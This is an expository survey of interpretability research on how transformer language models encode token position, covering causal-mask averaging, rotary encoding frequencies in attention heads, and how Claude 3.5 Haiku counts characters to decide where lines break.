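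### Models with no position encoding

The mask's contribution is easiest to study in models that have no other source of position information. Haviv and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of such a model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to classify tokens by position, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could predict positions fairly well, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as a probe of their model with learned position vectors. The predictions were precise near the beginning of a text and became less so further along. In the last few layers, all the models in the study lost much of this information.

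Haviv and colleagues also tested whether token order affects the model's output. They picked a token at random, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the model's loss in predicting it. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly what it would be if the model gave all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. This intervention on the input shows that the model is sensitive to word order, but it could be sensitive without using the absolute positions that the probe found. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in the model's training data.

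One conjecture is that the causal mask lets a model count how many tokens each token can attend to. Later work found ways this could happen.

### Counting with an average

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single layer is enough if the text begins with a special start token. Their construction reserves three coordinates of each activation. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others, and the third begins at 0. One attention head computes its keys from the first coordinate, so all the keys are identical and all the scores are equal. With *t* tokens to attend to, softmax gives each a weight of 1/*t*. The head's values copy the second coordinate, so its output is

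(1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + … + (1/t) × 0 = 1/t

In the first proof, an attention head writes 1/*t*, where *t* is the token's position, to the third coordinate of the token's hidden state. If the start token is at position 1, this value is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.01 at position 100. The MLP then converts 1/*t* into *t*. A second proof shows how later layers could use these positions to make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

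The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on small tasks and compared their attention patterns. The model with no position encoding had patterns most like those of a model that learns an adjustment to the attention score for each distance, and least like those of models with absolute position vectors or rotary encoding. The researchers did not intervene on the models to check whether any head computes 1/*t*.

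The second mechanism needs neither a start token nor training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analyzed a transformer with random weights and random input vectors. Its attention scores are all close to zero, so each token again takes an almost even average of the tokens up to its own position. If the vectors are independent and each entry has variance *v*, the variance of an entry in the average is

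Var((x_1 + … + x_t) / t) = (t × v) / t² = v/t

If attention averages equally over the tokens so far, and their values are independent with variance 1, the variance of the average is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.01 at position 100, because the values increasingly cancel out. Later layers could use the size of the attention output to estimate roughly a token's position.

This signal survives layer normalization, which gives all the vectors the same variance, because the model first adds the attention output to the token's own embedding, whose variance does not depend on position. With the settings that Chi and colleagues used, the embedding's variance is 0.0004 and the attention output's variance at position *t* is about 0.094/*t*. The embedding supplies about 2% of the total variance at position 4 and 30% at position 100, and rescaling the whole vector does not change these proportions.

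Chi and colleagues tested the idea by training probes on the untrained model. The probes could predict positions, and did better when the model had more layers. In a trained model, the variance in the lowest layer still fell roughly as predicted, but higher layers departed from the theory. This evidence also comes entirely from reading activations.

Both signals are proportional to 1/*t*, which changes less and less as the text goes on:

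| Position *t* | 1/*t* | Decrease at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The first mechanism is limited by how precisely the model can store and use the number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 round to the same value. The second mechanism also has sampling error. Estimating the variance from a vector with 768 independent, roughly normal entries gives a typical error of √(2/768), or about 5%. The error in *t* is therefore also about 5%, which is 0.2 tokens at position 4, 5 tokens at position 100 and 50 tokens at position 1,000. Chi and colleagues suggest that the probes of Haviv and colleagues became less precise later in the text because the variance flattens. The perplexity gap between the model with no encoding and the one with learned vectors grew from 0.04 for texts of 256 tokens to 0.15 for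 texts of 2,048, but such small differences are only weak evidence of the same effect.

Averaging also makes the results at nearby positions similar, since tokens 99 and 100, for example, average almost the same set of vectors. With an even average of independent vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the results at positions *s* and *t* is √(*s*/*t*), where *s* is the smaller. This gives 0.89 for positions 4 and 5 but 0.20 for positions 4 and 100. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* looks for this pattern in six-layer models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. It measures how often the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar activation. The figure was about 50% for the token embeddings and 80% to 95% after the first layer. Variance was a poorer guide to order in these trained models, and in one example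 the order was reversed in the last layer. The similarity pattern may therefore survive training better than the variance pattern, but the study relies on measurements and probes and doesn't test whether the models use the similarity pattern.

Averaging cannot record position when every token is identical. Gelberg and colleagues proved that a model with no position encoding then has the same activation at every position, since the average of identical vectors is the same vector. A distinct start token would make the activations differ.

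### The first few tokens

Dong and colleagues went beyond probing by removing the position part of the first four tokens in the attention computation and measuring the effect on the rest of the text. In the model with no position encoding, perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000, and the position parts of tokens after the 256th no longer resembled the original ones. Removing the position part of tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity only to 10.23. Keeping only the position part of the first four tokens raised it to 8.20. The later tokens' record of position thus depends on the positional information in the first few tokens.

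In another version of the model, whose attention could reach back only 512 tokens, each additional layer gave about 512 more tokens a distinct position part, as one would expect if the information spreads from the beginning of the text. Dong and colleagues also took the position parts that a model without a position encoding had learned within its 2,048-token limit, stretched them to cover longer texts, and used them to replace the model's own. The model could then handle such texts without further training. This is better evidence than the ablation that the model uses these vectors, because damaging a model is easier than extending its range.

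The results for the version with rotary encoding are harder to interpret. Removing the first tokens' position part again raised perplexity, this time from 6.06 to over 1,000. But when Dong and colleagues also removed the global mean, perplexity rose only to 12.28, even though this deletes more. This is possibly because heads give the first tokens a lot of weight, so leaving an average vector there makes the heads copy a lot of misleading information. The figure of over 1,000 therefore probably exaggerates how much the rotary model depends on the first tokens' position part.

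### Absolute position in rotary models

Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, and without a causal mask the stream seems to contain little information about absolute position. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of NeoBERT, a BERT-like model. With absolute position vectors, a probe predicted each token's position with an R² of 0.99 in the early layers. With rotary encoding, R² was between 0.06 and 0.32 across the layers.

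Rotary models with a causal mask distinguish absolute positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured this in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* For each head, they predicted the attention between two tokens from their distance alone, with a separate free parameter for every distance. They then added the two absolute positions to the prediction and recorded how much R² rose. The largest rise in any head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. The average in Llama was only 0.012, so distance and content matter far more than absolute position. Still, the effect was about the same on random tokens as on ordinary text.

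Ruscio and colleagues trace the effect to two sources, the causal mask and position information in the residual stream. With the mask, softmax divides each head's weights by a sum over the tokens so far. This sum has more terms later in the text, even if every score depends only on distance. For example, a head that attends equally to *t* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*t*. Removing the mask from the trained models cut the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size, and Ruscio and colleagues attribute the remainder to the residual stream. This split is approximate, because the models were never trained without a mask and removing it changes their activations. Most of the effect occurs within the first 25 tokens, where the sum changes fastest.

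The position information in the residual stream comes partly from the first token. Under a causal mask, this token can attend only to itself, so its own embedding determines its activation at every layer. In Llama, the first token is always the same start token, so it provides a fixed reference vector for later tokens. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token's embedding with a random token's, the residual-stream part of the effect fell by 40% over the first five positions. However, they had removed the mask, so the first token could also attend to the rest of the text. The result supports a role for the start token but doesn't isolate the path they describe.

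Many heads give the first token most of their attention, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Dong and colleagues attributed sinks to the position parts of the first tokens, since removing these from the queries and keys greatly weakened the sinks. Ruscio and colleagues found instead that the sink follows the start token in Llama and Mistral. When they moved that token to position 8, the sink moved with it, and the strongest heads gave it more than 90% of their attention. Putting an uncommon token at position 0 largely suppressed the sink there. The newer experiment is more convincing for these two models because moving the start token separates its effect from the effect of position, which averaging over texts with the same start token can't do. Qwen has no automatic start token, and its sink is whichever token comes first. In two of its heads, the identity of that token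 explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main direction of the head's output.

Ruscio and colleagues also tried to remove the record of position at a single point. One method was to delete the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position. They report that these attempts did not localize the effect.

### Removing the encoding after training

If a causal mask supplies so much information about position, a trained model might be able to work without its positional encoding. Gelberg and colleagues tested this with a method they call DroPE. They trained a rotary model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, removed the rotary encoding from every layer, and trained the model on another 2 billion. Its perplexity matched that of a model that kept the encoding for all 16 billion tokens, and was lower than that of a model trained without one. They also removed the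 encoding from SmolLM, an existing model with 360 million parameters, and recovered over 95% of its original performance after retraining it on fewer than 5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the number used in its original training.

The encoding seems to matter most early in training. At the start, all the token embeddings are close together, so their averages are too. Gelberg and colleagues proved that in a model with no encoding, this similarity persists through the layers and limits how quickly heads can learn to prefer particular positions. Chi and colleagues could read positions from an untrained model with probes, but the training signal for heads to use those positions is weak. Rotary encoding lets heads prefer certain distances between tokens from the start of training.

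Removing the encoding also helped with texts longer than those used in training. Gelberg and colleagues hid several facts in texts twice the training length and tested whether the half-billion-parameter models could retrieve one of them. The model with its encoding removed succeeded in 41.6% of trials, and the model that never had one succeeded in 36.2%. The ordinary rotary model always failed, and rescaling its rotations raised its success rate to 19.4% at best. After Gelberg and colleagues removed the encoding from Llama 2 7B and retrained it on 20 billion tokens, it averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

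DroPE removes rotary encoding from a model and then retrains all its weights. It shows that a model can learn to work without rotary encoding, but the original model may still have depended on it heavily. Gelberg and colleagues also didn't examine which of the averaging mechanisms, if any, replaced rotary encoding.

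## How do attention heads use rotary position encoding?

Rotary encoding gives each attention head a set of rotations, some fast and some slow. Heads that attend to the token at a fixed distance, such as one token back, rely mainly on the faster rotations, and heads that attend to tokens with particular content rely mainly on the slower ones.

### Rotation in one pair of dimensions

Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the arrow by an angle θ per token position, so an arrow from a query at position *i* turns by *i*θ and one from a key at position *j* turns by *j*θ. The rotation doesn't change the arrow's length.

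The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query arrow *q* starts at angle α and the key arrow *k* at angle β. After turning, they point at α + *i*θ and β + *j*θ, so this pair of dimensions adds the following to the attention score:

|q| |k| cos((i − j)θ + α − β)

The two positions appear only as the difference *i* − *j*. If both arrows have length 1 and the same starting angle, and θ is 1 radian, a query at position 5 and a key at position 3 give cos(2), or −0.42. Positions 105 and 103 give the same result. The head adds up the contributions of all its pairs to get the score, so the rotation affects the score only through distance. Absolute position can affect the score only if the queries and keys already contain information about it, as they can in a model with a causal mask.

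### Fast and slow pairs

A head with *d* dimensions has *d*/2 pairs. Counting from zero, pair *p* turns by base^(−2*p*/*d*) radians per token, where the base is a constant that the designers choose. The pair's period, in tokens, is 2π divided by this frequency. With a base of 10,000 and *d* = 64, each period is about 1.33 times the previous one:

| Pair | Radians per token | Period in tokens |
|---|---|---|
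| 0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 628 |
| 24 | 0.001 | 6,283 |
| 31 | 0.00013 | about 47,000 |

Su and colleagues listed the weakening of the link between two tokens with distance as an advantage of the encoding. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that this is probably not why it works. Attention scores fall with distance if every entry of the query and key is 1, but if the entries are drawn randomly from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance.

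### Which pairs pretrained heads use

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key arrows in Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. The product of the two lengths is the most that a pair can add to a score. On ten quotations from Shakespeare, the slow pairs had much longer arrows on average in every layer, while the fast pairs had notably long arrows mainly in the first and last layers. Slow pairs also had longer arrows in Llama 3.1 8B. The value vectors, which the encoding does not rotate, showed no such pattern in either model, so the rotation is probably the cause. But the lengths only limit how much a pair can contribute, and in this analysis the researchers didn't remove any pairs from the trained models to test their actual effect.

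In Gemma's first layer, two of the 16 heads had query and key vectors with unusually large components in the pairs of dimensions that rotate fastest. One of these heads attends to the current token and the other to the previous token.

### Building a previous-token head

A head can attend to the previous token regardless of what that token is. Suppose every token has the same query arrow and the same key arrow, and the key arrow starts θ ahead of the query arrow. The key at position *i* − 1 turns by (*i* − 1)θ, which puts it *i*θ ahead of where the query arrow started. The query at position *i* also turns by *i*θ, so the two line up exactly. At a distance of *D* tokens, the contribution to the attention score is proportional to cos((*D* − 1)θ), which is highest when *D* is 1.

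This works only with fast pairs, and one fast pair isn't enough. The table gives the cosine for single pairs with *d* = 64, and the average cosine for the four fastest pairs together:

| Distance | Slow pair (pair 24) | Fastest pair | Four fastest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.26 |

The slow pair hardly distinguishes these distances. The fastest pair separates the previous token from its neighbors, but its score is nearly as high at distance 7 because it has almost completed a turn by then. The four fastest pairs have different periods, so their contributions at distance 7 largely cancel. If the arrows are long enough to multiply the averages by 20, softmax gives the tokens at distances 0 and 2 less than 1% of the previous token's weight.

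Barbero and colleagues prove that longer arrows can bring the previous token's weight as close to 1 as desired, for texts up to any fixed length. A single head without position encoding can't do this. If the last two tokens are identical and have the same key, they get equal weights, so neither can get more than half. Later layers could avoid this problem by using position information from earlier layers.

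One way to test whether Gemma uses this construction is to compare its attention scores with the highest scores that the lengths of the query and key vectors allow. In the first-layer head that attends to the current token, the scores reached about 70% to 80% of the maximum. In the previous-token head, scores for the previous token reached only 18% to 45% of the maximum, but they were still well above that head's scores for the current token. Gemma's previous-token head therefore resembles the construction but doesn't match it closely.

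*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found heads that attend to fixed distances in Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, including some distances of over 500 tokens in Qwen. Before rotation, the queries in such a head all point in nearly the same direction, and so do the keys, as the construction requires. The score is then a sum of cosines that is almost the same for every text, and its peaks come mostly from the fast and medium pairs. The patterns also persisted on random prompts, which is good evidence that they don't depend on the text's content.

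Previous-token heads help models copy. In the sequence "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second A to B, because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has added information about A to B's activation. The induction head finds B by matching content and relies on the previous-token head for information about order.

### Cutting off the repeats

Real models show something similar to the fastest pair's second peak at distance 7. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3 8B put a considerable part of its attention on many other fixed distances. They call these "ghost" sub-diagonals, after the lines they form in a plot of the attention weights. They prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, scores arbitrarily close to the highest recur at infinitely many distances, whatever the frequencies.

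Changing pretrained models so that each pair contributes to the score only within its first period removed the ghosts from the Qwen head. Without retraining, the change also raised Qwen3 8B's score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0, and four of the five models tested improved. Cutting pairs off much earlier than one period made Qwen much worse.

Du and colleagues' intervention is strong evidence that these models mostly don't need the repetition, which some researchers had argued heads require to build their patterns. The intervention doesn't show that fast pairs are unnecessary, because it doesn't affect a distance of one token, which lies within the first period of every pair.

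### Why content channels fail at long range

A head that attends to specific content, such as a name mentioned earlier, should be able to do so at any distance. Slow pairs suit this because they rotate little between nearby tokens, but over a long enough text the cosine of their rotation angle changes sign.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. One slow pair helps make the start token the default. An ordinary token's query arrow in this pair is about (−4.1, 11.3). The key arrow is about (−2.5, 1.3) for the start token and (11.2, −3.5) for ordinary tokens. Without rotation, the pair adds 24.9 to the start token's score and subtracts 85.5 from an ordinary token's score.

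This pair turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or 94 degrees over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. With these arrows, the rotary formula gives a contribution of about 21 for a start token 8,000 tokens back, so the pair still favors the start token. The contribution becomes negative beyond about 11,000 tokens, and the pair favors ordinary tokens beyond about 12,000. Barbero and colleagues expect the mechanism to break on long texts but did not run the head on any. They do prove that, in a long enough text, some rearrangement of the tokens makes a head with a single rotating pair attend to the wrong token.

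A larger base postpones the failure. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would make about two full turns over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which reduces the rotation to about 15 degrees.

Another remedy is to stop rotating the slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues trained models of 2 billion parameters from scratch without rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.441, compared with 4.463 for ordinary rotary encoding and 4.859 for no encoding. On a second dataset, the change made almost no difference. Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead gave 4.459 on Wikipedia, also slightly better than ordinary rotary encoding, but was worse on the second dataset. The slowest rotations seem unnecessary at the 8,000-token length tested, but these small differences are weak evidence about long texts.

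### Positional and symbolic behavior

Calling a head "positional" or "content-based" after looking at its attention pattern is somewhat subjective. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions, based on how a head's attention scores change when the last token, which supplies the query, stays fixed and the tokens before it are rearranged. A head behaves positionally on an input if each position keeps its score whichever token is there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. Under these definitions, a head without position encoding always behaves symbolically, and any head behaves positionally on an input whose keys are all identical.

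A head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Urrutia and colleagues prove an approximate version:

variance of the scores ≤ P + S

*P* is the average squared change in the score at a position when another token takes that position, so it is zero for purely positional behavior. *S* is the average squared change in a token's score when the token moves, so it is zero for purely symbolic behavior. If both are small, the scores must be nearly equal.

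To measure this in pretrained models, they wrote prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the average attention to the two places before and after. Suppose a head gives the first place 0.3 and the second 0.1. If the values stay the same after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.6. If they change to 0.1 and 0.3, the scores are reversed. The scores are cosine similarities, so the lower one isn't zero.

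Urrutia and colleagues found that heads in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B were mostly positional, while heads in late layers were mostly symbolic. When they scored each rotary pair separately, slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. The researchers ran the same analysis on two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models.

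Part of this link follows from the rotary formula. A pair that barely turns over the whole prompt can't make scores depend much on position, so it will look symbolic in any model. Training determines how much each head relies on each pair. For example, one head in Gemma's layer 12 had its longest arrows in the slow pairs and some length in the intermediate ones, and it scored fairly high on both measures.

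The result for the fastest pairs may also be partly due to the method. Averaging attention over a statement of about six tokens would smooth out the effect of a pair that turns once every six tokens. The result doesn't conflict with the role of fast pairs in previous-token heads, since the test measures attention to whole statements, not to the token just before the query.

### Small models with restricted frequencies

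To test cause and effect, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch rather than changing the frequencies of these pretrained models. Each tiny model had one layer, one head and one rotary pair, and its inputs had 32 tokens and a query. The pair's frequency ranged from zero to one full turn over the input, so even the "high" frequencies were much lower than that of the fastest pair in Gemma.

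The index task gives the model a list of symbols and a number, and asks for the symbol at that position. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head behaving symbolically can't solve it. A positional head can solve it if every key has the same arrow and the query arrow's angle encodes the requested position. The trained models learned this arrangement, but they did well only when the pair turned fast enough.

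In the retrieval task, each symbol is paired with a number, and the model has to return the number for a given symbol. A simple positional head can't solve this, but a head with no rotation can. The trained models succeeded at low frequencies and did worse at higher ones, the reverse of the pattern in the index task.

In a third task, partial induction, a symbol appears several times with different numbers, and the model must output the number from its last occurrence. Models with one rotating pair failed, but models with one fixed pair and one slowly rotating pair succeeded, as the theory predicts. The fixed pair gives matching symbols a high score, and the slowly rotating pair adds slightly more to the score of the most recent one. If the second pair rotates too fast, its contribution can outweigh the match.

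When a pair's frequency was unsuitable, its accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the input. On the index task, a pair that was too slow did worst when the answer was in the middle. A token in the middle has close competitors on both sides, while a token at the edge has them on only one. On the retrieval task, a pair that was too fast did best when the answer was in the middle. Urrutia and colleagues note that the first pattern resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which large models fail to use information halfway through a long text. They don't test whether slow pairs cause that effect in large models.

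These experiments show that the available frequencies determine which tasks a single head can learn. A pretrained model has many heads, layers and MLPs, which could compensate for one head's limits.

### Different frequencies for different heads

The most useful rotation speed for a pair also depends on how much text the head has to cover. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained another one-layer, one-head model to detect whether a special token lay within a window of a given width. When the window was one token wide, the model used a band of fast pairs. With windows of 32, 128 and 512 tokens, it used progressively slower pairs. A narrow window requires a score that changes sharply from one token to the next, which slow pairs can't produce. With the standard frequencies, many pairs went almost unused, and letting the model learn its frequencies improved accuracy.

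Attention heads in pretrained models attend to very different amounts of text. Wang and colleagues measured a head's effective length as 1/Σα², where the α are its attention weights. This equals 1 if all the attention goes to one token and *L* if it is spread evenly over *L* tokens. In Llama 3 8B, one head had an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grew as the text got longer. Another head's effective length stayed between 1 and 2, and that head used only a few of its dimension pairs.

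They therefore made the frequencies learnable for each head, along with a factor that controls how sharply the head focuses. In a model of 430 million parameters trained from scratch, the final training loss fell from 2.692 to 2.663. When all heads had to share one set of learned frequencies, the loss was 2.685.

In the stronger test, Wang and colleagues froze the weights of a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, and adjusted only the frequencies and focusing factors, using 100 texts. At 64,000 tokens, eight times its original context length, the model scored 51.9 on RULER, a long-text benchmark. It scored 12.8 with YaRN, a common method that rescales the frequencies in the same way for every head. They isolated the benefit of separate frequencies in SmolLM2 1.7B, which scored 15.8 at the same length when each head had its own frequencies and 10.7 when the heads shared one set. In a smaller SmolLM2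 model, resetting the learned frequencies of one head at a time usually had almost no effect on long texts, but the effect was much larger for a few heads, and largest for the head most involved in retrieving facts.

### Predicting a head's role from its weights

The matrices that produce queries and keys limit what a head can do with rotation. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures this limit without running the model on any text:

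ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

*W_Q* and *W_K* are the query and key matrices, *R*(Δ) is the rotation for a distance of Δ tokens, and *I* stands for no rotation. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The average is over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. If ρ is zero, rotation can't affect the head's scores at any of these distances. If ρ is large, position could have a large effect on the scores, but it may not on a given text.

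Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated random sequences. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had ρ values within the bottom 7% to 30%. This fits their role of matching content. Many other heads also have a low ρ, so ρ can narrow down the candidates but can't identify induction heads on its own.

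Bento also applied YaRN to only the half of Mistral 7B's heads with the highest ρ. Perplexity on short texts rose from 7.6 to 12.9, compared with a rise to 19.4 when YaRN changed every head. Changing fewer heads would probably do less damage whichever heads were chosen, and Bento does not report a comparison with a random half.

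## How does a model count the characters in a line of text?

A model has to count characters to break lines of text at a fixed width, and no position encoding does this counting. Gurnee and colleagues traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to start a new line.

### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so models see many such texts in training. The study's main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. A space and the word "aluminum" need 9, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it needs only 4 characters, including the space.

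The passage doesn't state the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines, each of which limits the possible widths. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the width is from 49 to 52. Gurnee and colleagues established that the model makes approximate use of the earlier lines' lengths, but not how well it combines these limits.

For their main dataset, they removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a chosen width, which ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

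### Four views of the count

Usually two of the ten dictionary features for the character count are active at once. One feature responds mainly between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Both were active on the word "called", at 42 characters, because a feature can also respond slightly outside its main range. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features locate a token more precisely near the start of a line. Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with similar ranges, which suggests that the division isn't specific to one dictionary.

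The curve through the 150 average activations looks like a helix in the three main directions of its six-dimensional subspace and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. To compare this curve with the features, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations using only the ten features and averaged them again. The new curve followed the old one closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

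Each of the 150 logistic probes corresponds to one character count. The probe for 60 characters responds most strongly at 60, more weakly at nearby counts, and then slightly more strongly again further away. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after a similar effect in signal processing.

All four views describe the same object, but they have different uses. The researchers found the mechanism through the features, and they could remove or replace the subspace. The curve helps explain the computation, and the probes let the researchers examine what individual attention heads do with each count.

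### Why a good linear probe doesn't imply a line

The linear probe's R² of 0.985 is compatible with a curve, because a linear probe ignores every direction except its own. Suppose a model stored the count *n* at the point

(cos(2π*n*/150), sin(2π*n*/150), *n*/150)

These points form a helix that makes one full turn. A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 150) recovers every count exactly, with an R² of 1, although the points are far from any straight line.

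Despite the high score, the errors are also large enough to matter for this task. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters, the difference in length between "aluminum" and "tin".

### Why the curve ripples

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, which would keep them distinct but use 150 dimensions for one quantity. A single direction would need far fewer dimensions, but the vectors for high counts would have to be extremely long to leave a clear gap between neighbors. Layer normalization would remove much of this gap by rescaling the vectors to a fixed length. After rescaling, points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, so neighboring counts are at most 1.2 degrees apart on average.

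Gurnee and colleagues explain the compromise with a toy version in which the counts form a circle, so that there are no ends to complicate matters. Ideally, the vector for each count would resemble those of its neighbors and be perpendicular to all the others. That takes many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves that make up this pattern of similarity. For a very narrow pattern, the waves have nearly equal strength, and in five dimensions the vector for a count at angle *x* is approximately

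(1, √2 cos *x*, √2 sin *x*, √2 cos 2*x*, √2 sin 2*x*) / √5

The similarity of two counts separated by an angle *d* is then (1 + 2 cos *d* + 2 cos 2*d*)/5. The table compares this with an ordinary circle for 150 counts:

| Counts apart | Similarity on a plain circle | Similarity on the five-dimensional curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 45 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
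| 60 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The similarity between points on the five-dimensional curve falls below zero and rises again, which is the ringing seen in the probes. The extra dimensions put neighboring counts about 41% farther apart than on a plain circle of the same radius, and more dimensions would separate them further.

In a simulation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions also settled into a rippled curve when each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelled the rest.

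These arguments show that a rippled curve is a good compromise, but not that training produces it for this reason. Unlike those in the toy version, real character counts also have a beginning and an end, and their ranges widen. Simple waves still fit Claude's curve closely, explaining at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as possible.

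### Adding up token lengths

The model computes the count from its token embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. When the embeddings are averaged for each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lie roughly on a circle, with an oscillation along a third direction. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the token lengths into a running count of characters. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much.

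Each counting head uses the last line break as a starting point. For the first *s* tokens of a line, it attends only to the line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends only to the line break, its output indicates about 4*s* characters. Once its attention has left the line break completely, the current token must be at least *s* + *r* tokens into the line, and the output indicates about 4(*s* + *r*) characters. With *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, for example, the two estimates are 16 and 48 characters. The head also raises its output if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

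A single head gives only a rough estimate, so the model uses several with different values of *s* and *r*. In the first layer, each head's output moves along a nearly straight ray, and the curve appears only in their sum. For example, if one head's output grows in one direction until 50 characters and then stops, while another's begins to grow there in a different direction, the sum moves along the first direction and then turns. Heads in the second layer combine the first layer's estimate with the token lengths again to make it more accurate. Five first-layer heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers with an R² of 0.97.

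### Sensing the end of the line

The model stores the width of each completed line at the line break that ends it. It seems to compute this width by the same kind of counting, but with a partly different set of attention heads. Researchers don't yet know how the model combines the widths of several lines. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that favors recent lines.

Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the line's character count so far with the line width. The current token's query contains the count, and the line break's key contains the width. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width are most similar when the two are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the highest similarity rises to almost 1, and each width best matches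 a slightly smaller count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

A circle shows the principle. Suppose that the count *i* lies at an angle of *i*φ and the width *k* at *k*φ, and that the head's matrices turn the count forward by another *e*φ. The attention score is then proportional to

cos((*k* − *i* − *e*)φ)

which is highest when exactly *e* characters remain. If *e* is 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and a count of 62 matches a width of 70. One head can therefore detect an approaching boundary at any width. Rotary encoding makes scores depend on distance in a similar way, but there the designers fix the rotation and apply it to token positions. Here training has produced matrices that rotate a count the model computed in earlier layers.

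One dimension would not be enough for this method. If count and width were single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product. For a width of 50, that product is 2,100 at a count of 42 and 2,500 at a count of 50, and it keeps rising after that, so the score would have no peak to mark the boundary.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. Its output rises and falls as the line fills up, so it is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses sets of about three such heads, each with a different offset. One head's output varies most when there are up to 10 or between 15 and 20 characters left, another's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs forms an evenly spaced curve, and two directions account for 92% of its variance.

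### Deciding whether the next word fits

To predict a line break, the model needs a candidate for the next word and that word's length, as well as the remaining space. Eight characters are enough for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum". In the aluminum passage, a late feature raises the probability of a line break, and its two strongest inputs are a feature for the nearby boundary and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Other features lower the probability of a break when the next word just fits.

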